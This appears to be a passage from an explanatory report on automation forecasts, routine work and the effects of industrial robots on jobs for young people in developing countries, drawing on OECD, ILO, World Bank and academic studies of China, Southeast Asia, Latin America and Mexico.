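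The 9 per cent figure is also limited, because it includes only jobs that machines could do almost completely. If software can do half the work of every clerk in an office, none of their jobs counts as automatable, but the employer may need fewer clerks and stop recruiting. So the low figure is not a forecast of job losses either, and it may understate the risk to young people looking for a first job.

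Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) produced an intermediate estimate in *Automation, skills use and training*, another study for the OECD. They also started from Frey and Osborne's expert labels, but linked them to the tasks that individual workers reported in an international survey of adult skills. They used the survey's Canadian sample because it classifies occupations in finer detail (Quintini, 2019). Across 32 countries, 14 per cent of jobs had a probability of automation of at least 70 per cent, and a further 32 per cent had one between 50 and 70, according to a press report that beSpacific reposted. Together the two groups make up 46 per cent, or 210 million jobs, but only the first is comparable with the 47 per cent that Frey and Osborne found for the United States, because they counted only jobs with a probability above 70 per cent.

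### What the forecasts said about young workers

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Putting faces to the jobs at risk of automation* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini also found that student jobs and entry-level positions were more at risk than older workers' jobs, and that entering the labour market might therefore become harder. Workers in high-risk jobs took part in much less training than others.

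The pattern follows from the kinds of work beginners do. In OECD countries, most entry-level jobs for young people are in sales, personal services or elementary occupations (simple manual work such as cleaning). Nedelkoska and Quintini rated all of these as being at high risk of automation, according to Suta (2018).

It is hard to say how far this finding holds in poorer countries. A 19-year-old who washes dishes in a Bangkok hotel does much the same work as one in Madrid, and a machine could do it in either place. But most young people in low-income countries never get a job like that. They start out on a family farm or in a market, with no employer who might replace them with a machine, so the survey's questions about tasks at work would have little relevance to them. The finding is best read as a warning for the minority who do find wage work. It also concerns only what is technically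 possible, and a young dishwasher may keep her job for a long time because her wages are so low.

### What happened afterwards

If firms had cut the 56 per cent of salaried jobs in the ILO's estimate at a steady pace over twenty years, about 28 per cent of the region's 2016 salaried jobs would have gone by 2026. In Thailand, which both the ILO and the World Bank included in their estimates, Jacques reports that youth unemployment was only 3.9 per cent in 2025. This makes it very unlikely that large numbers of young people there were looking for work and failing to find it, although unemployment can stay this low even when wage jobs are lost.

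The Philippines offers a closer test. Frey and Osborne put most office support work at high risk and named telemarketers specifically. The country's outsourcing firms do this kind of work and still employ about 1.3 million people, by the World Bank's count. Some of them may lose their jobs to generative AI, but the forecasters had a different technology in mind, and those losses would come after most of the first decade had passed without a collapse in employment.

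In the poorest countries, total employment doesn't show whether automation has reduced wage jobs, because people without one make work for themselves whether or not firms are buying machines. A fair test would compare the number of wage jobs with the number firms would have offered without automation, which nobody can observe directly. Slower hiring could therefore have done some harm that the available figures miss. But the Thai and Philippine figures show no sign of losses as large as the headline shares suggested.

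According to the forecasts, machines could do most of the work in these jobs. Many readers took this to mean that firms would install the machines within a decade or two. The forecasts of what machines could do have held up better than this expectation about adoption, although the forecasters were wrong about which jobs would be hardest to automate. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected software to write legal documents soon, and it now does. But they thought software would not master creative work or conversation for decades, and cited the failure of chat programs to pass as human. Software now writes, draws and converses well, while robots still struggle with irregular objects. For this reason, newer indices of exposure to generative AI start from a different list of tasks.

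The claim about adoption has failed so far. The ILO's twenty-year period runs until 2036, so firms could still catch up, but they are far behind the pace that the headline shares implied. The World Bank's lower shares were an improvement, but they allowed only for the delay before a technology arrives. Research by Comin and Mestieri, which Frey and colleagues described, suggests that a larger problem is how widely people use a technology once it has arrived. The delay has shrunk greatly, from 131 years for steam and motor ships to get from Britain to Indonesia to 11 years for computers to get from the United States to Vietnam. But the gap in use between rich and poor countries has grown over the past two centuries, and it accounts for 82 per cent of the increase in the income gap since 1820. A country can therefore have its first robots within a few years and still have very few of them decades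 later.

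## Has routine work disappeared from developing countries?

The forecasters expected conventional software and machinery to take over routine work first, so if automation had reached poor countries on a large scale, routine jobs there should have declined, as they did in rich countries. *Are Automation and Trade Polarizing Developing Country Labor Markets, Too?* (Maloney and Molina, 2016) cites a study of 16 European countries where the employment share of middle-paid occupations fell by an average of 8 percentage points between 1993 and 2006, while most of the best-paid and worst-paid occupations grew. Economists call this job polarisation and attribute it mainly to computers and partly to trade, because many middle-paid workers were clerks, machine operators and assemblers.

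Researchers disagree about whether routine work in developing countries grew, shrank or hardly changed, even when they study roughly the same years. Much of the disagreement comes from how they decide which jobs are routine.

### Scoring jobs by American descriptions or by workers' answers

The older method uses American job descriptions, as Frey and Osborne did. Das and Hilgenstock (2018), in *The Exposure to Routinization*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, start from ratings of 330 American occupations. Each has a rating from zero to ten for its routine, manual and abstract content, and the three combine into one score:

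score = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

An occupation scores high if it has a lot of routine work compared with non-routine work. Proofreaders, cashiers and office clerks score near the top, and farmers, firefighters and kindergarten teachers near the bottom. Das and Hilgenstock average the scores over all of a country's workers and call the result the country's exposure to routinisation. They assume that an occupation is equally easy to automate in every country.

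The newer method uses workers' own answers. Lewandowski, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Technology, Skills, and Globalization*, combined surveys from 47 countries. Most of the data come from PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills in high- and middle-income countries, and STEP, a World Bank survey of town dwellers in poorer ones. A worker's routine score rises if she cannot change the order of her tasks, fills in forms at least once a month and never gives presentations. Her analytical score rises if she solves problems, writes programs, or regularly reads news or professional journals. Her interpersonal score rises if she supervises others or gives presentations. The index is:

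routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln((analytical + interpersonal) ÷ 2)

Suppose two clerks both score 2 for routine tasks. One scores 1 for both analytical and interpersonal tasks, so her index is ln 2 − ln 1, or 0.69. The other also solves customers' problems, so she scores 3 for analytical tasks and 1 for interpersonal tasks. These two nonroutine scores average 2, so her index is 0. She does as much routine work as her colleague, but it makes up less of her job. Lewandowski and colleagues then rescale the index so that 0 is the American average and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely American workers differ.

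The survey measure uses the questions that best reproduced the American scores for American workers, so the two methods broadly agree in the United States. Their rankings of occupations are also similar in the richest countries, with a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8, but the correlation is only 0.4 to 0.5 in the poorest countries surveyed. Managers, professionals and technicians do more routine work in poor countries than people with the same titles do in rich ones. Clerks' work, however, is if anything less routine in the poorest countries, so the clerk who copies figures into a ledger by hand may not be typical.

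The choice of method matters a lot for street traders. The American scores put them among the least routine workers, because street selling in the United States involves dealing with people a lot. Applied to Ghana, Bolivia or Indonesia, where street traders are common, these scores imply that shop, office and market workers do less routine work than managers. Lewandowski and colleagues consider this implausible, and workers' answers in those countries suggest that such jobs are fairly routine.

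But the survey questions measure dealing with people only by supervision and presentations, so they miss the work of a market trader who bargains with customers all day. The poorest countries also score low on the routine tasks themselves. Their overall index is high mainly because few people there do analytical or supervisory work, so a high index does not mean that software could do the job.

### What happened between 2000 and 2017

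In *Global Divergence in the De-Routinisation of Jobs*, Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2022) extended the survey method to 87 countries with about 2.5 billion workers, three-quarters of world employment. For countries without a survey, they predicted each occupation's routine score from income per head, internet use, years of schooling and involvement in international supply chains. They then combined these scores with the number of people in each occupation from 2000 to 2017.

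The average score for routine work fell steeply in high-income countries but barely fell in low- and lower-middle-income countries. When Lewandowski and colleagues instead applied the American scores to every country, routine work seemed to decline at about the same pace everywhere.

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of scores can change the measured trend. Suppose that 5 in every 100 workers in a poor country leave machine operating, which scores 1, and become managers. If managers there score −1.2, as they might in the United States, the country's average score falls by 0.11. If they do more routine work and score −0.4, the average falls by only 0.07. A poor country's mix of occupations can therefore become more like a rich country's while its workers still do more routine work than those in the rich country.

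The gap in routine work between the poorer countries and the richest ones widened by about 10 per cent. When Lewandowski and colleagues also allowed the tasks within each occupation to change over time, the gap between the low- and lower-middle-income group and the richest countries grew by 40 per cent. They also found that low- and middle-income countries had almost 90 per cent of the most routine quarter of the world's jobs in both 2000 and 2017, but only about 76 per cent of all jobs in 2017.

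These figures are partly based on other estimates. Each country ran its survey only once, so there is no data on whether occupations became more or less routine over time. The main results hold each occupation's tasks fixed and track only movement between occupations. The model used to estimate scores for countries without surveys explains between 13 and 41 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the occupation. It also leaves out nine countries poorer than Kenya. Little is therefore known about what happened in the poorest parts of Africa, though they had so few factories and offices that there was little routine wage work to lose.

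### Why other studies find a rise or a fall

Das and Hilgenstock measured exposure to routinisation in about 85 countries since 1990, using fixed American scores for how routine each occupation is. They found that exposure rose in developing countries and fell in rich ones, though it was still lower in developing countries in 2015. It rose in most of Asia, in the developing countries of Europe and in many low-income countries, and hardly changed in Latin America. They interpret the rise as evidence that automation had not displaced workers in developing countries on any large scale.

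In *Technology, Offshoring and the Rise of Non-Routine Jobs*, Reijnders and de Vries (2017) found that the share of nonroutine jobs rose in 37 of 40 rich and emerging countries between 1999 and 2007. They sorted jobs into 11 occupations and counted production and clerical work as routine. The nonroutine share rose by more than four percentage points in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, and by less in China and Poland.

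The treatment of farming probably explains much of the difference. Farmers have some of the lowest routine scores in the American ratings, so in Das and Hilgenstock's measure almost anyone who leaves a farm for a factory or a shop raises the country's exposure. Reijnders and de Vries leave farming occupations out. In an invented country with 100 workers, 50 farm at first, 20 do routine work in factories and offices, and 30 do other work, such as teaching or driving. Ten years later, 38 farm, 24 do routine work and 38 do other work. Routine work has grown from 20% to 24% of all jobs, but has fallen from 40% to about 39% of jobs outside farming.

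| How the researcher treats farmers | Routine share at first | Routine share ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| As nonroutine workers | 20% | 24% |
| Left out | 40% | 39% |
| As routine workers | 70% | 62% |

All three rows describe the same country, which has more factory and office jobs than before. Lewandowski and colleagues use graded scores instead of two categories, and they score farm work as more routine in poorer countries. For a school-leaver looking for a wage job, the rise from 20 to 24 matters more than any of the percentages.

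The World Bank's 2016 report on digital technology concluded that middle-skilled routine occupations were shrinking across most of the developing world, with China, Ethiopia, Argentina and Nicaragua among the exceptions. Das and Hilgenstock object that the report, like Reijnders and de Vries's study, treats whole groups of occupations as routine although the jobs within them differ greatly. They also say the two studies contradict each other on China, India and Poland.

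### Did the middle of the labour market shrink?

Maloney and Molina avoided routine scores and counted people in broad occupational groups, using census records from more than 60 developing economies and 13 rich ones. They compared each group's share of employment after 2000 with its share in earlier censuses. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Occupation | Rich countries | Developing countries |
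|---|---|---|
| Managers | +2.9 | +0.5 |
| Professionals | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| Technicians | +6.3 | +2.3 |
| Clerks | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Craft workers | −3.6 | −0.7 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Service and sales workers | +0.9 | +5.2 |
| Elementary occupations | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Skilled farm and fishery workers | −4.8 | −11.4 |

In developing countries, the only statistically significant changes were a fall in farming and rises in service and sales, technical and professional jobs. Clerical and factory occupations roughly held their share of employment. The estimated fall for machine operators was larger in rich countries, but it was also uncertain. Elementary work did not grow in rich countries either, so even there the figures show a decline in mid-level jobs without growth in jobs at the bottom.

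There were a few early signs of polarisation in individual countries. The number of machine operators and assemblers fell in Indonesia in the last decade covered, and grew more slowly than other occupations in Brazil and Mexico during the 2000s. But in Vietnam, between 1999 and 2009, machine operators grew faster than every group except professionals. Maloney and Molina called their paper "very preliminary", and their broad census groups put some factory labourers together with cleaners and street vendors. They reached a similar conclusion in *Is Automation Labor-Displacing in the Developing Countries, Too?* (2020), which also considered robots.

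The review *Is there job polarization in developing economies?* by Martins-Neto, Mohnen and Treibich also describes polarisation in emerging economies as "only incipient". It gives two main reasons: firms there have adopted little of the technology, and some of these countries have received routine jobs from abroad.

Polarisation also poorly describes what losing routine jobs would mean in many poor countries. Reijnders and de Vries point out that occupations rank differently by pay from country to country. A machine operator may earn a middling wage in Germany but more than most workers in a country of small farmers and street traders. If factory jobs disappeared there, the losses would be near the top of the pay scale, and people who would have taken those jobs would have to look for much lower-paid work.

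### How offshoring moves routine work to poor countries

Routine tasks can be written down as a series of steps, which makes them easy both to program and to hand over to a supplier in another country. Firms in rich countries could therefore cut their own routine jobs either by buying machines or by moving the work to countries with lower wages. As a result, routine work could grow in one country while it shrank worldwide.

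Reijnders and de Vries separate the effects of technology and relocation by counting all the workers who contribute to a final product, wherever they live. For a car assembled in Germany, this includes the workers in Poland who make its parts. If the whole chain needs fewer routine workers, they attribute the change to technology. If it needs the same number but more of them are in Poland and fewer in Germany, they call it relocation.

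Suppose such a chain has 1,000 routine jobs, 800 in Germany and 200 in Poland. New machines remove a tenth of the jobs in each country, which leaves 720 and 180. The carmaker then moves 150 of the German jobs to Poland, where workers are equally productive. Germany ends with 570 routine jobs and Poland with 330. The chain has lost 10 per cent of its routine jobs, but the number in Poland has risen by 65 per cent.

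Technology raised the number of nonroutine jobs relative to routine ones in every country. Relocation had the opposite effect in China, Poland and Turkey, which gained routine work from abroad. But technology had a larger effect, so routine work still declined as a share of non-farm jobs in all three. The period includes China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and Poland's into the European Union in 2004, when relocation should have been unusually strong.

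In the survey data, routine work is also linked to trade. Lewandowski and colleagues measured the foreign share of the value of each industry's output, which is high when local workers do one step in a long supply chain, such as final assembly. Work was more routine in industries where this share was high, especially in manual jobs. For workers as a whole, the link was nearly twice as strong in countries about as poor as Indonesia as in countries at the sample's average income, and it disappeared at the income level of the United States.

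### Can anyone separate technology from the other causes?

While computers spread through developing countries, young people were staying in school longer, trade was growing and workers were leaving farming. Each of these trends changes the mix of jobs, and they affect one another. For example, better-educated workers make computers more useful, and cheap communications help firms manage suppliers abroad.

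Lewandowski and colleagues estimated how much each factor accounts for the differences in routine work between countries:

| Factor | All workers | Manual and elementary occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (computer use) | 41% | 25% |
| Workers' schooling, literacy, age and sex | 28% | 1% |
| Trade and foreign investment | 12% | 7% |
| Mix of industries | −23% | 0% |
| Total accounted for | 58% | 33% |

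The negative figure for the mix of industries means that poor countries do more routine work than their industries alone would predict. Some of them have a smaller share of workers in manufacturing than rich countries do. The second column matters more for young people with little schooling, and in that column the model leaves two-thirds of the differences unexplained.

The table compares countries at a single point in time, mostly between 2011 and 2016, so it does not show what would happen if a country bought more computers. Countries where many people use computers at work also have steadier power, larger firms and better managers, and any of these might change how firms divide up tasks. The share of workers using a computer differs by about 25 percentage points between the United States and China, and a difference of that size is associated with 40 per cent of the gap in routine work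 between them. But in industries where fewer than 40 per cent of workers use a computer, computer use is almost unrelated to routine work. Much of the developing world was probably still in that range, so the first computers may have had little effect on routine jobs there.

Reijnders and de Vries do study change over time, but they define technology very broadly. If managers reorganise paperwork across a supply chain and need fewer clerks, that counts as technology even if nobody has bought a machine. Their finding that technology dominated is therefore compatible with a smaller role for computers and robots.

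Das and Hilgenstock stress that the sharp fall in the price of machinery relative to other goods, which gave rich-country firms a reason to automate, was largely absent in developing countries. They found strong support for the view that exposure rose because workers moved from farming into industry and services and because trade expanded. The move out of farming is the easiest of these causes to see. Maloney and Molina's developing-country figures include an 11-point fall in the farming share, more than twice as large as any other change. The effect of technology was clearer in the differences between poor and rich countries than in the changes within poor countries.

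### What this meant for young workers

Young people do more routine work than older people. In the survey data from 46 countries, 16 of them low- or middle-income, Lewandowski and colleagues compared workers of the same sex, education, literacy and industry. Those aged 16 to 24 scored 0.20 higher on the routine index than those aged 25 to 34. For comparison, workers with only primary schooling scored 0.28 higher than those with secondary schooling, and women 0.24 higher than men.

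After the age of 25, the pattern depends on the occupation. Among managers, professionals and technicians, work stays less routine at older ages. In office, sales and manual jobs, workers over 55 do more routine work than those aged 25 to 34. This would fit a career path in which beginners in skilled occupations do the routine tasks and then move on, while workers in other occupations have much less room to advance. But it may also reflect differences between generations, since each survey interviewed people of different ages at one time and did not follow them as they aged.

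The ILO's August 2026 report on youth employment suggests that some of these jobs are becoming scarcer. According to Altiorem's summary, *Global employment trends for youth 2026* (2026), the report describes a "hollowing out" of middle-skilled work such as clerical support and sales. Paul (2026), in *Global youth jobs in jeopardy as unemployment rises and middle-skilled work shrinks*, adds manufacturing and writes that the ILO considers the decline a key reason young people find it harder to start work. Technical jobs in fields such as science and engineering have kept growing in all country income groups, but few people can enter them straight from school.

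These findings do not show that clerical and sales work is shrinking in the poorest countries. Paul instead describes the problem in developing economies as a lack of secure, formal jobs. In Maloney and Molina's earlier census data, service and sales work increased its share of employment in developing countries faster than any other kind of work. The ILO's report covers younger workers and more recent years, so that growth may have stopped. Or it may have continued mainly in street trading, which statisticians count as sales work but where a beginner has no employer.

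If routine jobs decline, the loss may fall mainly on newcomers, as it did when German factories adopted robots, or on people who already have such jobs. The cross-country studies of routine work cannot show which, because they compare only the totals for each occupation. Following people born in the same years from one census to the next could help. If fewer 15- to 24-year-olds hold clerical jobs in 2010 than in 2000, but those who were that age in 2000 have mostly kept theirs, the decline came from reduced hiring. If the older group has also left clerical work, existing workers lost or gave up their jobs.

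Growth in an occupation is easier to interpret, because it cannot come only from existing workers staying in their jobs. Maloney and Molina's estimates imply that developing countries had on average about twice as many machine operators and assemblers after 2000 as in earlier censuses, and about 80 per cent more clerks. Some of the earlier censuses date from the 1960s and 1970s, and the workforce also grew, so the increase was not a boom in factory hiring. Firms must still have hired many people who had never done this work, although some were probably adults leaving farms rather than teenagers leaving school.

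## What have robots done to factory jobs in developing countries?

Developing countries employed far more machine operators and assemblers after 2000 than in earlier decades, but census counts cannot show how many they would have employed without automation. Economists can better estimate the effect of industrial robots, because robot makers report how many they ship to each industry in each country. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry body that collects these reports, defines an industrial robot as a machine that runs automatically, moves along three or more axes and can be reprogrammed for other tasks. This definition includes welding arms in car plants but excludes ordinary sewing machines and conveyor belts.

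Robots can affect factory jobs in a poor country when local firms install them, or when firms in rich countries install them and then buy less from abroad. Economists have studied both effects with much the same method, and the results differ a lot between countries. Nearly all of this research concerns conventional robots, which repeat set movements in orderly surroundings, and the data mostly end between 2014 and 2022.

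### Where the robots are

Factories around the world had 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. They installed 542,000 that year, according to International Federation of Robotics figures quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). High-income countries have about 17 robots for every thousand manufacturing workers. In *Future Jobs*, a World Bank book on East Asia, Arias, Fukuzawa and colleagues (2025) calculated that China would reach that level in 2026 if robot numbers kept growing at their 2018–22 pace. Viet Nam would need about 13 years, Malaysia 19 and Thailand 28. Indonesia and the Philippines still have few robots.

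Wages explain much of this pattern. By the book's estimates of robot prices, robots pay for themselves in lower-income countries only in industries that use simple, cheap models, such as rubber and plastics. That industry had 72.5 per cent of all the robots in the Philippines in 2022. Robots for car plants are the most expensive, and in East Asia only the countries with higher wages use them widely. Robots could technically do some of the work in textiles, but labour in developing countries is so cheap that few firms have bought them. The research on robots is therefore mostly about cars, electronics, metal and plastics, and little of it covers sewing, which has given many young women their first wage.

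### Comparing towns with different industries

No statistical office counts robots town by town. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found a way round this for the United States, and most later studies have copied it. They estimate how exposed each area is from the industries it had before the robots arrived:

exposure of an area = sum over industries of (the industry's share of the area's jobs × robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide)

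Suppose a country has 10 robots per thousand workers in electronics and 40 in car making. A town with 20 per cent of its jobs in electronics and 5 per cent in car plants has an exposure to robots of 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 40, or 4 per thousand workers. A town with 2 per cent of its jobs in electronics and none in car plants has an exposure of 0.2. Researchers then check whether jobs and wages grew more slowly in more exposed towns as robots spread.

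A simple comparison of robot numbers and employment could mislead, because firms may buy robots when business is booming or when workers are hard to find. Employment and robot numbers would then move together for reasons other than the robots' effect on jobs. Researchers deal with this by using an "instrument", a substitute measure that local conditions cannot have influenced. They take robot numbers from the same industries elsewhere, usually in Europe, since a labour shortage in São Paulo, for example, does not make German carmakers buy robots. They then use only the part of local adoption that these numbers predict.

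The method still assumes that nothing else happened to the same industries at the same time. This is a strong assumption for electronics and cars, which have the most robots and have also been changed most by trade agreements and foreign investors. Robots in Europe might also directly reduce a developing country's export orders, and the method would then count the resulting job losses as an effect of the country's own robots.

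Even when these assumptions hold, the method measures only differences between areas. Suppose robots make goods cheaper, which adds 3 per cent to jobs everywhere, but a town exposed to robots also loses 2 per cent of its jobs to them. That town and a town with no robots both end up with more jobs than before, yet the estimated effect of robots is a loss of 2 per cent. National totals such as "robots destroyed 300,000 jobs" require the further assumption that effects shared by all areas are small.

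### China: losses for people who already had jobs

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, used a national survey to follow 7,098 people who were between 16 and 59 years old and had wage jobs outside farming in 2010. The survey returned to the same people every two years until 2016. The researchers took each city's industries from the 2000 census and used robots in nine European countries as the instrument.

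When a city's exposure rose by one standard deviation, the chance that one of these workers had a job fell by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 per cent. Most of those who lost work became unemployed and kept looking. Hourly pay fell by 7.8 per cent for those who stayed in work, but they worked 8 per cent longer, so their yearly earnings hardly changed. The losses depended heavily on schooling and also on age:

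| Group of Chinese workers | Fall in employment, relative to the group's average |
|---|---|
| Middle school or less | 9% |
| High school | 3.5% |
| Three-year college or more | no significant effect |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 5% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 5% |
| Aged 45 to 59 | 9% |

Young workers also saw no significant fall in hourly pay. In cities exposed to robots, they were less likely to leave the labour force and more often took technical training, while many older workers retired early. However, *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023), another study of Chinese workers, found that robots improved physical health but raised mental stress, most of all among younger and less educated people.

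The age pattern seems reassuring about young workers' risk of losing a job, but the study cannot measure how robots affect young people's chance of getting one. Everyone in the sample had a wage job in 2010, so it leaves out people who started looking for work later, the group that matters most here. A girl who was 14 that year and looked for her first factory job in 2015 does not appear, whether or not she found one.

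### Indonesia: more robots and more factory jobs

Indonesian factories imported few robots before 2008 and many more between then and 2015. Calì and Presidente (2021), in *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country*, combined labour-market figures with records of individual plants for those years and found that robots increased manufacturing employment overall. Plants with robots became more efficient and sold more at home and abroad, which created more work than the robots replaced.

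Workers did not share equally in the gains. In the same paper, Calì and Presidente found that robots were associated with a lower share of output going to labour and a larger pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers. A plant can employ more people and still pay them a smaller share of its earnings.

### Viet Nam and its neighbours: more jobs for graduates, fewer for machine operators

Arias and colleagues applied the local-exposure method to five countries in Southeast Asia: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam. They used robots in 54 countries as the instrument. Employment and average pay rose more in areas with more exposure, mainly because of gains among workers with tertiary education. Hourly wages fell for people with only primary schooling.

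The book estimates that between 2018 and 2022 robots created about 2 million formal jobs for skilled workers in the five countries, or 4.3 per cent of such jobs, and displaced 1.4 million low-skilled formal workers, or 3.3 per cent. Its chapter on robots instead puts the gains at 1.67 million jobs for people with tertiary education. Both are extrapolations from differences between areas, not counts.

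In Viet Nam, which has more detailed data, Arias and colleagues estimate that robots displaced about 67,000 low-skilled formal workers between 2018 and 2022 and created about 255,000 formal jobs for people with tertiary education. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 15,000 to 119,000 workers displaced and 39,000 to 471,000 jobs created. Most of the lost jobs were held by machine operators, assemblers, craft workers and labourers, and informal work became more common among low-skilled workers in districts exposed to robots. Total employment of people with little schooling hardly changed, probably because those who lost formal jobs found informal ones.

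Employment rose for all age groups in exposed districts, but the gains were weaker and less certain for those over 50. Hourly wages rose significantly for workers aged 15 to 32 and 33 to 49, but not for older ones. However, the book reports effects by age and by schooling separately. The average gain for people under 33 could combine a large gain for graduates with a loss for those who left school at 15, and the schooling results suggest that it does.

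Some of the gains attributed to robots in Viet Nam may also reflect the arrival of new factories. Between 2014 and 2020, robot exposure rose by no more than 0.005 robots per thousand workers a year in the typical district, but by at least 0.8 in the top 1 per cent of districts. Most of the robots went to industrial zones where foreign companies were the main employers. In the same years, new trade agreements, government incentives and the tariff dispute between China and the United States were bringing more factories to Viet Nam, especially in electronics. The instrument removes only part of this problem, because electronics firms all over the world were installing robots while some of them were moving production to Viet Nam.

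A 2022 study by Jongwanich, Kohpaiboon and Obashi, which Arias and colleagues cite, found a more modest effect in Thailand, where automation mostly encouraged workers to acquire more skills and displaced few of them.

### Latin America: young people lose formal jobs

Argentina, Brazil and Mexico use the most robots in Latin America, though still few. Between 2004 and 2016, Mexico's stock of robots grew from 2,500 to 20,000 and Brazil's from 200 to over 10,000, while Argentina, which had almost none at first, reached 2,000. *The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023) compared 91 urban areas and states in the three countries over those years, using robots in 22 European countries as the instrument.

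They found that an extra 0.027 robots per thousand workers, the average yearly increase, raised unemployment by 0.10 percentage points relative to areas without such an increase. It also raised the share of employees without pension rights, their measure of informality, by 0.23 points. Formal salaried jobs became scarcer. Unemployment would probably have risen more if some people who lost formal jobs had not found informal work. Labour markets were improving in most areas at the time, so exposed areas typically still improved, but less than others.

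The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, which is too large for robots alone to explain. An increase of 0.10 percentage points is one extra unemployed person for every thousand in the labour force. Dividing that by 0.027 robots gives nearly 40 extra unemployed people per robot, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo found a loss of about six jobs per robot in the United States. Brambilla and colleagues urge caution, and suggest that firms buying robots were probably also installing software or outsourcing work, so the measure captures several changes at once.

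Unemployment and informality rose most among people aged 18 to 35 and hardly at all among those over 50. Brambilla and colleagues explain that older workers are expensive to replace because of their longer service and specific skills, while young people find fewer formal openings and end up unemployed, in informal jobs or working for themselves. Unemployment rose only among people with no more than primary schooling. People who had finished secondary school lost the most formal jobs, and some of them moved into informal ones.

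De Souza and Li (2023), in *Robots, Tools, and Jobs*, studied Brazil and distinguished robots from "tools", their term for machines that complement workers. Robots considerably reduced the jobs and wages of low-skilled machine operators, while tools raised them by about as much. They still find a sizeable loss of jobs from robots in their 2025 revision. A factory that buys new equipment may therefore need more or fewer operators, depending on the type of machine, and a study that counts only robots misses the gains from tools.

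### Why Indonesia gained jobs and China lost them

Calì and Presidente's explanation is that the first robots in a country raise productivity more than later ones. A factory installs its first robots where they help most, perhaps on a step that people do slowly or badly, and later ones where they are only slightly cheaper than workers. Suppose each batch of robots takes over 4 per cent of the labour in a product. If the first batch cuts costs by 5 per cent and sales rise by 10 per cent, the factory needs 5.6 per cent more workers (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). If a later one cuts costs by only 1 per cent and sales rise by 2 per cent, the factory needs about 2 per cent fewer workers (1.02 × 0.96 = 0.979).

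Calì and Presidente point out that Indonesia had far fewer robots in the years they studied than any other country with comparable research. They also show that employment tends to fall as robots spread in OECD countries, which already have many, and to rise elsewhere. In their later paper, *Robots For Economic Development*, they use plant data to argue that falling returns to robots explain the difference.

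Other evidence does not fit the idea that the first robots are always the most useful. Argentina and Brazil also had few robots, but workers in their exposed areas did worse. In rich countries, the studies that find job losses mostly cover the early period of adoption, up to about 2007, while studies of later years mostly find gains, according to the review of research in Arias and colleagues' book. If the first robots were the most useful, the gains should have come first. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, also cites a 2021 study by Fu and colleagues, in which robots raised labour productivity in developed countries but had no significant effect in developing ones.

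Sales growth probably matters more for factory jobs than how early a country adopts robots. Factories that export can grow by taking orders from competitors in other countries, while those that sell at home may grow mainly by taking orders from other domestic factories. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) notes that French and Spanish firms with robots expanded while their competitors shrank. Growth in the firms that adopt robots therefore does not prove that an industry employs more people. Indonesian plants increased their exports, so some of the jobs they gained may have come from other countries.

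China may also have had more robots that saved little money. Giuntella and colleagues report that several provinces subsidised robots heavily, and that Guangdong alone promised to spend 150 billion dollars on robots and automation centres. Firms may buy subsidised robots that are barely cheaper than the workers they replace, which would be "so-so" automation, the worst case for workers. Giuntella and colleagues do not test whether the subsidies had this effect, so it is a guess.

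Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Suppose a city's factories employ 10,000 people, install robots, dismiss 500 and hire 900 newcomers for a new production line. Factory employment rises by 400, so a study of total employment shows a gain. A study that follows the original 10,000 people shows a loss, unless all 500 find other work. The Indonesian study measured total employment, while the Chinese study followed individual workers, so both results could be right even for a single country.

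Differences in whom the studies count may also explain why robots seem to have hurt older workers most in China but young people most in Latin America. Brambilla and colleagues count everyone aged 18 to 35 in an area, including people who have never had a job, so they can detect a fall in hiring. But the Vietnamese data also cover everyone in an area, and young people there gained, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Schooling could be another reason, as Arias and colleagues suggest that older workers in East Asia have less education than those in rich countries and do more of the routine manual work that robots can take over.

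### Robots in American factories and jobs in Mexico

Mexico is a good place to study the effects of foreign robots because much of its industry depends on the United States. Since 1965, export factories called maquiladoras have imported American parts free of tariffs, assembled them and sent the finished goods back. They accounted for 4 per cent of Mexico's manufacturing jobs in 1980 and 28 per cent in 2002.

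In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) adapted the local-exposure method to trade between Mexico and the United States. He used each Mexican area's jobs in export factories in 1990, rather than all local jobs, and counted American robots only to the extent that their industry relied on imports from Mexico. A robot in an American electronics plant therefore raises the measured exposure of a Mexican town that assembles electronics for export, while a robot in American construction adds very little. His instruments were robots in nine European countries and an index of how easily industries can move work abroad.

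In an area with average exposure, the share of working-age people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less between 1990 and 2015 than it would have without American robots. Faber estimates that this amounts to about 270,000 jobs nationally, assuming that cheaper goods and other benefits spread little between areas. All of the effect came after 2000, when robots became much more common. It was stronger for men than for women, and strongest for machine operators with no more than primary schooling. By 2014, areas with average exposure also exported about 1,600 dollars less per worker than they otherwise would have, while exports per worker grew by about 8,200 dollars on average over the decade.

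This fits reshoring, in that some American firms may have brought production home from Mexico and others may have stopped sending new work there. Faber's data cannot distinguish between the two. A young person looking for a first job loses as much when a factory is never built as when one closes.

Faber breaks his results down by sex, schooling, occupation and industry, so they do not show how much of the loss fell on newcomers. One hint about teenagers is that jobs in education rose slightly in exposed areas. Faber suggests that more pupils may have stayed in high school because there were fewer factory jobs to leave for. Earlier research had found that more pupils left school when export factories opened.

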